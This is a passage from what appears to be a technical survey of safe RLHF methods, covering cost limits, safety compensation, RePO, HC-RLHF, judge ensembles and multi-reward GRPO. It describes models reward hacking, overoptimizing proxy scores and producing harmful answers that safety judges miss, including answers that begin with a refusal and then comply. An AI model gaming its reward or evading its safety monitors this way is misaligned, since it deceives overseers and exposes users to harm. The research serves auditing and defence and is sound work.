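| Write a polite complaint to a landlord | −6 | −1 |
| Which cleaning products make a poisonous gas? | +4 | −1 |
| How can I secretly read my partner's messages? | +3 | −2 |
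| **Average cost** | **−2** | **−1.5** |
| **Unsafe answers** | **2 of 4** | **0 of 4** |

Both models meet a limit of zero on average cost, although half of model A's answers are unsafe. A stricter limit of −1.8 makes things worse, because model A still passes but model B, whose answers are all safe, fails. Model A could also make its vaccine answer 4 points safer and its spying answer 4 points more harmful without changing its average.

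In Safety Gym, each step has a cost of 0 or 1, so the safest possible episode has a cost of zero. Safe episodes can therefore offset unsafe ones only up to the limit, and not at all if the limit is zero. The cost model in Safe RLHF can score an answer far below zero, so a very safe answer can offset unsafe ones even when the limit is zero.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". They picked training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost made the model no safer on those prompts. In these experiments, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training.

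Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C)\big] = 0$$

RePO counts negative costs as zero and requires the resulting average to be zero or less, which is possible only if every answer has a cost of zero or less. This average is (0 + 0 + 4 + 3)/4 = 1.75 for model A and 0 for model B. In each batch, RePO trains the safe answers for helpfulness alone. For the unsafe answers, it subtracts the cost times a penalty weight, which grows with this average up to a maximum. With Peng and colleagues' step size of 0.1, model A's answers would raise the weight by 0.175, whereas under Safe RLHF with a limit of zero they would lower the multiplier.

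They compared the methods on two small models. The cost model judged answers to one set of prompts, and GPT-4o judged answers to a mostly different set:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
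| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF clearly shows compensation, where safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average. Its average cost was almost 7 points below the limit, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe. RePO reduced that share to less than a tenth, and the reward model also scored its answers as more helpful than those from Safe RLHF.

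The comparison on Alpaca-7B is less fair to Safe RLHF, because Peng and colleagues used the released version 1.0 of Dai and colleagues' model, not the version from the third round. RePO also fails to meet its own requirement, since 4 to 9 per cent of its answers still had a positive cost. The zero-gap theorem does not apply here, because it requires a policy that beats the limit by some margin, and RePO constrains an average of non-negative numbers, which cannot go below zero. RePO's penalty weight never falls, so a developer can no longer use it to tell whether the constraint has slack, and the average of the positive costs is more useful to plot.

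*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, called RAD. RAD ranks a model's answers by cost and compares each with a reference model's answer of the same rank. It then requires the total improvement to reach a set amount. If every rank counts equally, a model could still meet the requirement by making its safest answers even safer. The developer can prevent this by giving more weight to the most harmful answers, or by counting only those.

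The cost model rated 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 97 per cent for the version of RAD that counts only the worst answers, though the reward model rated this version as less helpful. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, RAD's advantage nearly disappeared. GPT-4o-mini chose RAD's answer in 28.6 per cent of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 24.9 per cent, and the results varied by several points between training runs. Of four other versions, which gave more weight to bad answers without ignoring the rest, two won about 30 per cent of comparisons and lost about 20 per cent, while another lost slightly more often than it won.

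### A final test on held-out prompts

A model can meet its cost limit during training by luck, because training estimates the average cost from small batches. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, which sets aside some prompts before training and releases the finished model only if it passes a statistical test on them.

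During training, the method adds a safety margin to the measured cost, so that the model is likely to pass. Afterwards, the model answers the $m$ held-out prompts. If the costs have mean $\bar{C}$ and standard deviation $s$, the test computes an upper bound on the true average:

$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The number $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chance of error the developer accepts. If $U$ is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the earlier model.

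Suppose the average cost is −0.3, the standard deviation is 8 and the accepted chance of error is 10 per cent. With 4,000 prompts, the upper bound on the average cost is −0.3 + 0.16 = −0.14, which is below the limit of zero, so the model passes. With 100 prompts, the bound is −0.3 + 1.03 = 0.73, so the same model fails. The developer has to provide enough evidence of safety, because testing on fewer prompts raises the bound.

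This test helps auditing because it gives a definite claim about the finished model, with a stated chance of error. It also avoids relying on a training log's average, which can hide swings between safe and unsafe policies. An outsider with the model, the cost model and fresh prompts could repeat the test.

The experiments provide limited support. In 30 trials with an accepted error rate of 10 per cent, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the trials are independent, this is just enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below 10 per cent. But every model passed the safety test, so the trials don't show the test stopping an unsafe one. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits from 0 down to −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

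The guarantee covers only the average cost, so model A from the four-prompt example could pass with enough prompts. It also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. A more serious weakness is that Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on rankings alone, without the safe and unsafe labels. As the refusal example showed, adding 4 to every cost doesn't change a ranking, so nothing in the training ties zero to the boundary between safe and harmful answers. The test can therefore show with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, but not that zero is an acceptable level of harm.

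### Objections to the cost model and the multiplier

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues object to both main parts of Safe RLHF. They argue that rankings are a poor basis for a safety cost. When annotators compare two harmless answers, they must rank one as more harmful, which pushes its cost up. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so Pandit and colleagues expect the rankings to overwhelm the labels and push the costs of some safe answers above zero.

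Dai and colleagues' training formula partly addresses this. It includes both answers' labels in every comparison, so if an answer appears in four comparisons, its label is counted four times. The labels therefore gain influence along with the rankings.

Pandit and colleagues give examples that are harder to dismiss. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock and is told that it isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this answer as unsafe, along with a refusal that called an attack on government databases "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues conclude that the cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. Such a cost model would penalize a language model for explaining why it refuses, and could miss harmful answers written in neutral language.

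The replacement is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, which agrees with human judgements about 92 per cent of the time. It scores each answer between 0 and 1, which also reduces compensation because no answer can score below 0 and build up a large credit. However, the labels are strict, because annotators mark any information that could help someone do harm as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent purpose.

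Pandit and colleagues also object that a multiplier needs tuning and guarantees safety only on average over the course of training. They replace it with a fixed penalty on the excess over the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C] - d\big)$$

This has the same form as charging the delivery company only for collisions above 0.01 per trip. A policy within the limit receives no penalty, so one that breaks the limit can score higher only if its extra reward exceeds its penalty. If average rewards differ by at most 10 points, a penalty weight of 1,000 ensures that the highest-scoring policy exceeds the limit by at most 10/1,000 = 0.01.

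The guarantee is weaker than the word "certifiable" suggests. The theorem applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. Because costs lie between 0 and 1, the theorem is useful only if the weight is larger than the range of rewards, but Pandit and colleagues used a moderate weight chosen without reference to the size of the rewards. They also deliberately kept the limit on the average cost, because they expected a limit on every answer to make training brittle.

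Human evaluators preferred the model with the revised cost model and fixed penalty in about 60 per cent of comparisons. Because both changes were made together, this figure doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

### Applying the limit without retraining

A developer can also apply the limit when the model answers a question. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model and a cost model score them, and the system returns the answer with the highest $R - \lambda C$.

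If one answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1, the first is preferred when $\lambda$ is below 2/3 and the second when it is above. The developer finds the right $\lambda$ using a small set of sample prompts. Raising $\lambda$ never increases the expected cost, so a simple search is enough. The developer tries a value, checks whether the estimated cost is above or below the limit, and adjusts $\lambda$ accordingly.

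The trade-off is easy to inspect because one number controls it. An auditor could repeat the search in a fraction of the time retraining would take, and a developer could tighten the limit without training a new model. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, choosing among complete answers worked better than the other methods that leave the model unchanged and came close to methods that retrain it.

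But the limit again applies to the average cost, and the chosen $\lambda$ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the samples. The safety also comes from the selection step, so anyone who can run the language model directly can skip that step.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) tries to make multiplier training more dependable. It divides objectives into soft ones, which get fixed weights, and constrained ones, which get multipliers. As its title indicates, it aims to prove that the last policy converges, not just the average over training.

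### How far to trust a low recorded cost

In Safety Gym, a cost of 1 means the robot touched something it should have avoided, whereas in Safe RLHF, a cost above zero means a neural network predicts that people would call the answer harmful. All these methods make the predicted cost low, but a low prediction is only as reliable as the network that produces it.

Peng and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. The cost model rated 91 per cent of the answers from Safe RLHF's Alpaca model as safe, while GPT-4o rated 51 per cent as safe. Some of the gap comes from the two evaluations using different prompts, and GPT-4o may have been too strict. But the cost model had also supplied the training signal, so the language model had learned to write answers that the cost model scores well.

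*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examines what such judges miss. Jev is a commercial model that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. With high confidence, it passed 30 (11.2 per cent) of the 267 test answers that people had labelled harmful, but it never flagged a harmless answer with high confidence. Two open safety classifiers missed similar shares of the harmful answers, and each missed about half of the 30 that Jev had passed. If their errors were independent of Jev's, each would have missed only about three of those 30, so a second automated judge catches fewer of the first one's mistakes than its overall error rate suggests.

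Lee and colleagues then used Jev's probability as the reward on harmful prompts. Their training had no separate limit, but it shows what happens when a model learns from an imperfect safety judge. Other judges, which had no influence on the training, scored the same answers. In the main run, answers that one of these judges rated harmful but Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent of all answers to harmful prompts. But the harm that Jev could detect fell faster, so Jev missed a growing share of the harm that remained, and a record of its scores would have overstated the improvement.

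Small changes to the reward made the problem worse. When Lee and colleagues turned Jev's probability into a pass or fail, the rate of confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. The models still did better than before on HarmBench, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem. When they used one of the open classifiers as the reward, missed harm, as measured by a reference judge, doubled in one of two runs. Most of the missed answers began with a refusal and then provided what the user had asked for, like the murder-weapon answer that Dai and colleagues found three years earlier.

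People are a better check, though an imperfect one. Two annotators reviewed 200 answers from late in training. Their final labels were "harmful" for only 13.3 per cent of the answers that Jev had confidently passed and another judge had flagged, so the automated judges had greatly overcounted the misses. But two of the strongest language models available flagged only one of the ten confidently passed answers that were labelled harmful. The annotators also often disagreed, and they did not both mark any of those ten answers as harmful.

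An auditor who receives only a log of costs cannot find such misses, because the log records them as safe. The auditor needs the answers too, including a sample of those with the lowest costs, and people to read them.

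## Reward model ensembles and limits on each component

A developer who distrusts a reward model can train several, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. The models in an ensemble all score the same quality, while separate channels score different ones, such as helpfulness and harm. If five models score an answer's helpfulness and one gives a very different number, an overseer knows that the helpfulness score is doubtful. But an answer that is both helpful and harmful can get five high helpfulness scores. A separate harm score can expose that answer, though an overseer can't tell from a single harm score when it is wrong. A developer can do both by training an ensemble for each channel.

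Ensembles and component limits both aim to prevent overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the measured reward after the real quality of the answers has begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's judgements, then optimized the language model against the proxy. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

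### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of an ensemble into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \beta\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

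The first is the average and the second is the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement, which is the variance of the scores times a weight $\beta$. Suppose three reward models score three answers, and $\beta$ is 0.1:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.93 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 1, 1, 10 | 4 | 1 | 2.20 |
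| Bad answer that all three overrate | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.93 |

The mean ranks the answer with the single score of 10 above the good answer, and the two conservative rules reverse that order. But every rule gives the top rank to the answer that all three models overrate. Its scores are no more spread out than the good answer's, so disagreement between the models gives no reason to doubt it.

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' set-up with open models. The five reward models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data, differing only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

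They first tested best-of-n selection, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers to a prompt, with n up to 12,500. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Neither conservative rule led to any overoptimization, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

With reinforcement learning, the conservative rules only reduced overoptimization. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

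When the language model in the experiments trained on the mean of the five scores, the variance among them almost tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5 times with noisy ones, which would have warned a supervisor who plotted it. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20 per cent. The gold score confirmed that the answers had improved, but a developer without a gold score could not be sure. Once training penalizes disagreement, a flat variance curve can mean either that the answers are good or that the model has found errors that all the reward models share.

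### Errors that every member shares

Later the same year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, making 25 for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretrained networks scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

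Ensembles whose members had different pretraining were the most robust. In summarizing Reddit posts, an evaluator preferred the answers chosen by such an ensemble to the starting model's answers 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which probably inflated all three figures. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used a language model that had not been trained on those preferences as the evaluator.

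Even the ensembles with different pretraining had errors in common:

- **Helpful dialogue:** about 8 per cent of the answers in the human preference data were lists. After training with the ensemble, about half were.
- **Summaries trained for quality:** average length doubled, and so did the longest passage copied from the source.
- **Summaries trained for factual accuracy:** the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

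All the reward models in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to training moving the answers far from the data that the reward models learned from. The models' scores tend to differ on borderline cases close to that data, but on answers far from it, the models can all extend the same mistaken pattern in the same direction.

The researchers found the changes by measuring length, lists, copying and numbers separately from the reward. These measurements are separate channels, like separately tracked safety costs, and they revealed changes that five scores for overall quality had missed. However, this method requires someone to think of measuring those features in the first place.

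### When disagreement gives a warning

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement misses shared errors. Their theory covers reward models and language models used as judges. In its simplest form, each judge's score is the true quality of the answer plus a shared error $c$ and an error $u_j$ of the judge's own. If these errors are independent of each other and there are $J$ judges, then

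$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

The shared error does not appear in the second formula. If the shared error has a variance of 0.6 and each judge's own error has a variance of 0.4, the mean of four judges has an error variance of 0.7, and their expected disagreement is 0.3. With a hundred judges, the error variance is still 0.604. If the judges instead share no error and each has an error variance of 1, four of them disagree more, at 0.75, but their mean is more reliable, with an error variance of only 0.25.

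An ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its members share. If three reward models each score an answer 5, its quality may be 5, or it may be 1 and all three scores may be 4 too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so an auditor needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks the answer or a person who reads it.

Shared errors do more harm when the highest-scoring of $K$ answers is chosen, because that answer's score is likely to contain a large error in its favour. If the judges' errors follow a normal distribution and the mean's error has variance $v$, the mean score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, leaving aside any constant bias for the prompt. For 32 answers, this bound is 2.6 with one judge whose error variance is 1. It falls to 1.3 with four independent judges, but only to 2.2 with the example's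 four judges, which share most of their error.

A common summary of such results is the effective number of judges. If the errors of $J$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is about as reliable as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were worth about 1.5. Three other groups estimated the same quantity for language models prompted to act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1 per cent of items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more information than a new prompt. Hossain,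 Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared small open models with leading commercial ones.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models from different companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
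| Hossain and colleagues, leading and open models together | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of general comparisons, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On safety comparisons, their correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right only 68 per cent of the time. The mixed panel was right on 71 per cent of the safety comparisons, but the three leading models did better on their own on general comparisons.

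Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels. If a label is wrong and three accurate judges all reject it, they appear to share an error. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the measure of quality cannot be distinguished from an error common to all judges. They can remove this effect by using two measures with unrelated errors, but such measures are hard to get outside subjects like mathematics.

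Auditors who ignore the correlation can draw false conclusions. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly compared preferred and rejected responses on panels of 100 examples. On one type of question, counting each of the ten judges' votes as separate evidence produced a statistically significant difference in 28 per cent of panels where treating each example as one observation did not. They also found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the majority vote can become less reliable even as average correlation falls.

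Evidence is mixed on whether disagreement among reward models is a useful flag for individual answers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that the spread among ten reward scores reflects real differences in what the models learned rather than noise. But the ten models shared one network and differed only in small final layers, so the spread was unlikely to reveal mistakes in the shared part. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also built their ensemble from copies of one pretrained model, though they retrained every layer of each copy. According to Afrin and Shihab, that earlier study found that disagreement was only weakly related to error, and that using it to choose examples for people to label worked no better than choosing at random.

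Two reward models can also appear to disagree when they rank every answer identically, because nothing fixes where each model's zero lies. The same is true of cost models trained only on rankings. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented such false disagreement by training each model's scores for a pair of answers towards a sum of zero. An auditor who compares raw scores without a similar correction may be measuring differences in where the zeros lie.

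Afrin and Shihab tested the combination rules on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the result. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. The mean of five reward models picked a correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems, although about 37 per cent had at least one correct answer. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement did not do measurably better. The five-model ensembles beat single reward models by 2.8 percentage points and overstated the quality of the chosen answers less.

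The test was narrow, since the language model got only 3 per cent of its answers right, but its results do not support the advantage that Coste and colleagues found for conservative rules. Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical guarantee on how far errors can distort the selection. They had only 80 pairs of answers, which made the guarantee too loose to rule anything out. A useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

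### A separate limit for each reward

An ensemble is meant to make one score more trustworthy. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead prevent training from pushing a score past the point where it is useful. Their method is for composite rewards, which add together scores for different qualities. They consider early stopping a poor remedy for such rewards because the components stop being useful at different times.

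Moskovitz and colleagues use limits to mark how far a measurement can be trusted, whereas limits on collisions or harmful answers set how much harm is acceptable. A score's "proxy point" is their term for the value at which increasing the score further begins to reduce quality.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a real person's reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers estimated the quality that these rewards were supposed to track by averaging six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the real reply and three of variety.

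To find the proxy points, they trained the model on one reward at a time, with five runs for each, and plotted quality against the reward score. In both cases quality rose and then fell. Because the rewards are correlated, the scores at these two peaks were not the best limits for training on both rewards together.

A made-up example shows how overlap can move the peak. Let $a$ and $b$ be how far training has raised two scores, and suppose that quality is

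$$Q = 12a + 12b - a^2 - b^2 - ab$$

The last term represents the extra loss in quality when both scores rise together, perhaps because both reward repeating stock phrases. If training raises only $a$, quality peaks at $a = 6$, where $Q = 36$. By symmetry, raising only $b$ gives the same peak at $b = 6$. Raising both to 6 also gives $Q = 36$, which is no better than raising one alone. Quality is highest when both scores are 4, where $Q = 48$.

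Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a curved surface to quality as a function of both scores, ignoring regions with few data points. They used the scores at the surface's highest point as the limits, which were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. This point is an estimate, and none of the runs had reached it.

Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting version $\pi_0$ while requiring each score $J_i$ to equal its limit $\theta_i$:

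$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) = \theta_i$$

The KL divergence measures how much the model's choice of words has changed. Each reward has its own multiplier, which the researchers convert to a weight between −1 and 1. Unlike the multiplier for a safety cost, this multiplier can become negative when a score stays above its limit, and training then lowers the score. A second version requires each score only to reach its limit, so its weights never become negative. A third maximizes the usual sum of rewards but requires each score to stay at or below its limit.

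The first two versions produced better quality than ordinary training with fixed weights. The comparison was fair in one respect, because the researchers chose the fixed weights from ten runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The method with multipliers also held up better than the fixed weights when they trained for three times as long. The version with ceilings did worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

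The scores mostly met the limits, though in the second version the intent score drifted above its proxy point. Setting the limits 10 per cent lower or higher reduced quality, and limits taken from the fitted surface worked better than limits found by training on each reward alone.

Finding the limits takes many runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting them during a single run twice as long as usual. They used a search procedure to choose a pair of limits, trained the model to reach them, measured quality, and then repeated the process with another pair. This gave strong results with much less computation, although the search sometimes settled on a pair that was better than similar pairs but not the best overall. They caution that few pairs of limits were achievable in their task, which made a reasonable pair easier to find.

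Others have since extended the approach. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies it to a learned reward model and uses a gold model to find the proxy point. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts limits to the GRPO training method and tries to ensure that a rising multiplier enforces its limit more strongly.

### How an auditor can check the limits and the scorers

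An auditor with the training log can easily check whether the intent score was near 0.48, but not whether 0.48 was the right limit. A city council can choose an acceptable collision rate but has no way to choose an intent score, so the developer has to justify the limit with the runs used to set it, the measure of quality, and tests of nearby values.

The weakest part of that justification is the measure of quality Moskovitz and colleagues used. They chose it because it rose and then fell as each reward increased, and they say they did not intend it to model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that limits can prevent overoptimization when a developer can measure true quality at least occasionally, but not that people would have preferred the replies.

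The limits also depend on each other. Moskovitz and colleagues say one advantage of composite rewards is that developers can retrain or replace one component without affecting the rest. But if correlation between components moves the proxy points, replacing one component can make the limits on the others wrong. An auditor should ask whether the developer re-estimated those limits after the change.

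Each component's scorer needs checking too, and Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show how a natural way of doing so can fail. Suppose an answer succeeds only if it is both harmless and correct, and a scorer separates harmful from harmless answers perfectly. An auditor repeatedly picks one successful and one failed answer and records how often the scorer rates the successful one as safer, counting ties as half. If a share $q$ of the failed answers are harmless but incorrect, the result is

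$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

When half of the failures are harmful, the perfect scorer gets 0.75. After training has removed most of the harm, perhaps only 4 per cent of failures are harmful. This improvement in the language model lowers the same scorer's result to 0.52, barely better than chance.

Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on mathematics problems where answers also had to follow a required format. Training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42 to 98 per cent, and the format scorer's audit result fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although the scorer still ranked successful answers above badly formatted ones 99.5 per cent of the time. A worse scorer can even get a better audit result. In a test on emotions in text, an annoyance scorer that also used information about gratitude was worse at detecting annoyance than one that did not (0.57 against 0.68), but it scored higher when compared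 with overall success (0.68 against 0.44).

They do not claim that any particular developer audits scorers this way, but acting on such a result can cause damage. In an experiment with heart recordings, retraining a scorer on overall success made it worse at detecting the kind of failure it was meant to catch and led to more constraint violations in every comparison. Keeping examples of those failures in the training data prevented the damage. An auditor testing a cost model therefore needs a stored set of harmful answers, because a well-trained language model may no longer produce enough new ones.

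## What a summed reward hides during language-model training

Even accurate rewards can produce a bad training signal when a developer adds them together. Three studies from 2026 trained language models on several rewards at once, such as one point for a correct answer and another for a short one. In most of the experiments, each reward measured what it was meant to. The models' accuracy still fell in many runs, because the training algorithm learned from a sum in which brevity could make up for a wrong answer.

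### How GRPO turns scores into credit

All three studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to PPO, which needs a second network to predict how well an answer will score. If the answers in a group have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ with mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$, answer $i$ receives the credit

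$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. Lambert explains that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same credit.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths question and earns one point for being correct and one for being short:

| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
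| Careful working, right result | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Quick guess, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Another quick guess, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Long working, wrong result | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

The totals have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct answer gets the same credit as each of the two wrong guesses, so guessing gets twice as much credit in total as careful working. A person can see the problem in the two middle columns, but the algorithm uses only the totals.

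### What normalizing each channel restores

Dividing by the standard deviation removes further information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show this with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The pair of totals can take six values, but GRPO turns them into only two training signals. Their method, GDPO, computes the credit for each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives three:

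| Totals of the two answers | Credit when summed first | Credit when normalized first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

When GRPO compares two answers, an answer that beats the other on both rewards gets no more credit than one that beats it on only one. GDPO gives more credit for beating it on both, then rescales the credit across the whole training batch so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger.

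In the four-answer example, normalizing each channel first gives the correct answer a credit of 0.63 and each guess 0.37, because correctness is rarer than brevity in that group. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to rewards that can take any value, such as scores for the accuracy and fluency of image captions. It proves that if the other answers in a group stay the same, GRPO gives an answer the same credit for any mix of scores with the same total.

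In five runs of training a small model to use software tools, average accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, while correct formatting was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. On maths problems with a length limit, GRPO's correctness score began to fall after about 400 of 500 steps. The average length score stayed almost perfect, but the longest answers in each batch grew sharply. A developer who records a score separately can therefore still miss a problem by logging only its average.

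GDPO does not set which reward matters more. If the fourth answer in the example were also a wrong guess, the correct answer would get +1.5 for correctness and −1.5 for brevity, which cancel out, and the model would learn nothing from the group. On the AIME mathematics competition, the smallest model that Liu and colleagues trained was right 29.8 per cent of the time before training, 23.1 per cent after GRPO and 29.4 per cent after GDPO. GDPO avoided most of the drop in accuracy seen with GRPO but did not raise accuracy above its level before training.

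Putting every score on the same scale can also do harm. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a judge model that scores answers on several criteria. Equal weights did not give the criteria equal influence, because the judge separated good answers from bad more sharply on some than on others. But when the researchers used the true labels to equalize the criteria, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another. Rescaling had also magnified the noise in criteria that the judge could barely assess. GDPO rescales differently, but it also risks amplifying weak signals.

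### A total that rises while accuracy falls

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed the problem during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 10,000 maths problems. The model could earn up to one point each for accuracy, correct formatting and keeping to a length budget, and all three rewards had equal weight.

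Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. Judged by the total alone, these were the best five steps of the run so far, but a separate plot of accuracy would have shown the model getting worse at maths.

This change raised the total reward. A short, well-formatted wrong answer scores 2, while a correct answer that is long and badly formatted scores 1. Yuan and colleagues call this "aggregation-induced reward hacking", where each reward is meaningful but training exploits how the rewards are combined.

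The drop in accuracy is also hard to reverse, because GRPO can reinforce correct answers only in groups that contain some. With groups of eight answers per question, and assuming every question is equally hard, about 9 per cent of groups would have no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, compared with 47 per cent at 0.090.

Yuan and colleagues then tested several training methods on three sets of maths problems. The last column is the plain average of the other three:

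| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
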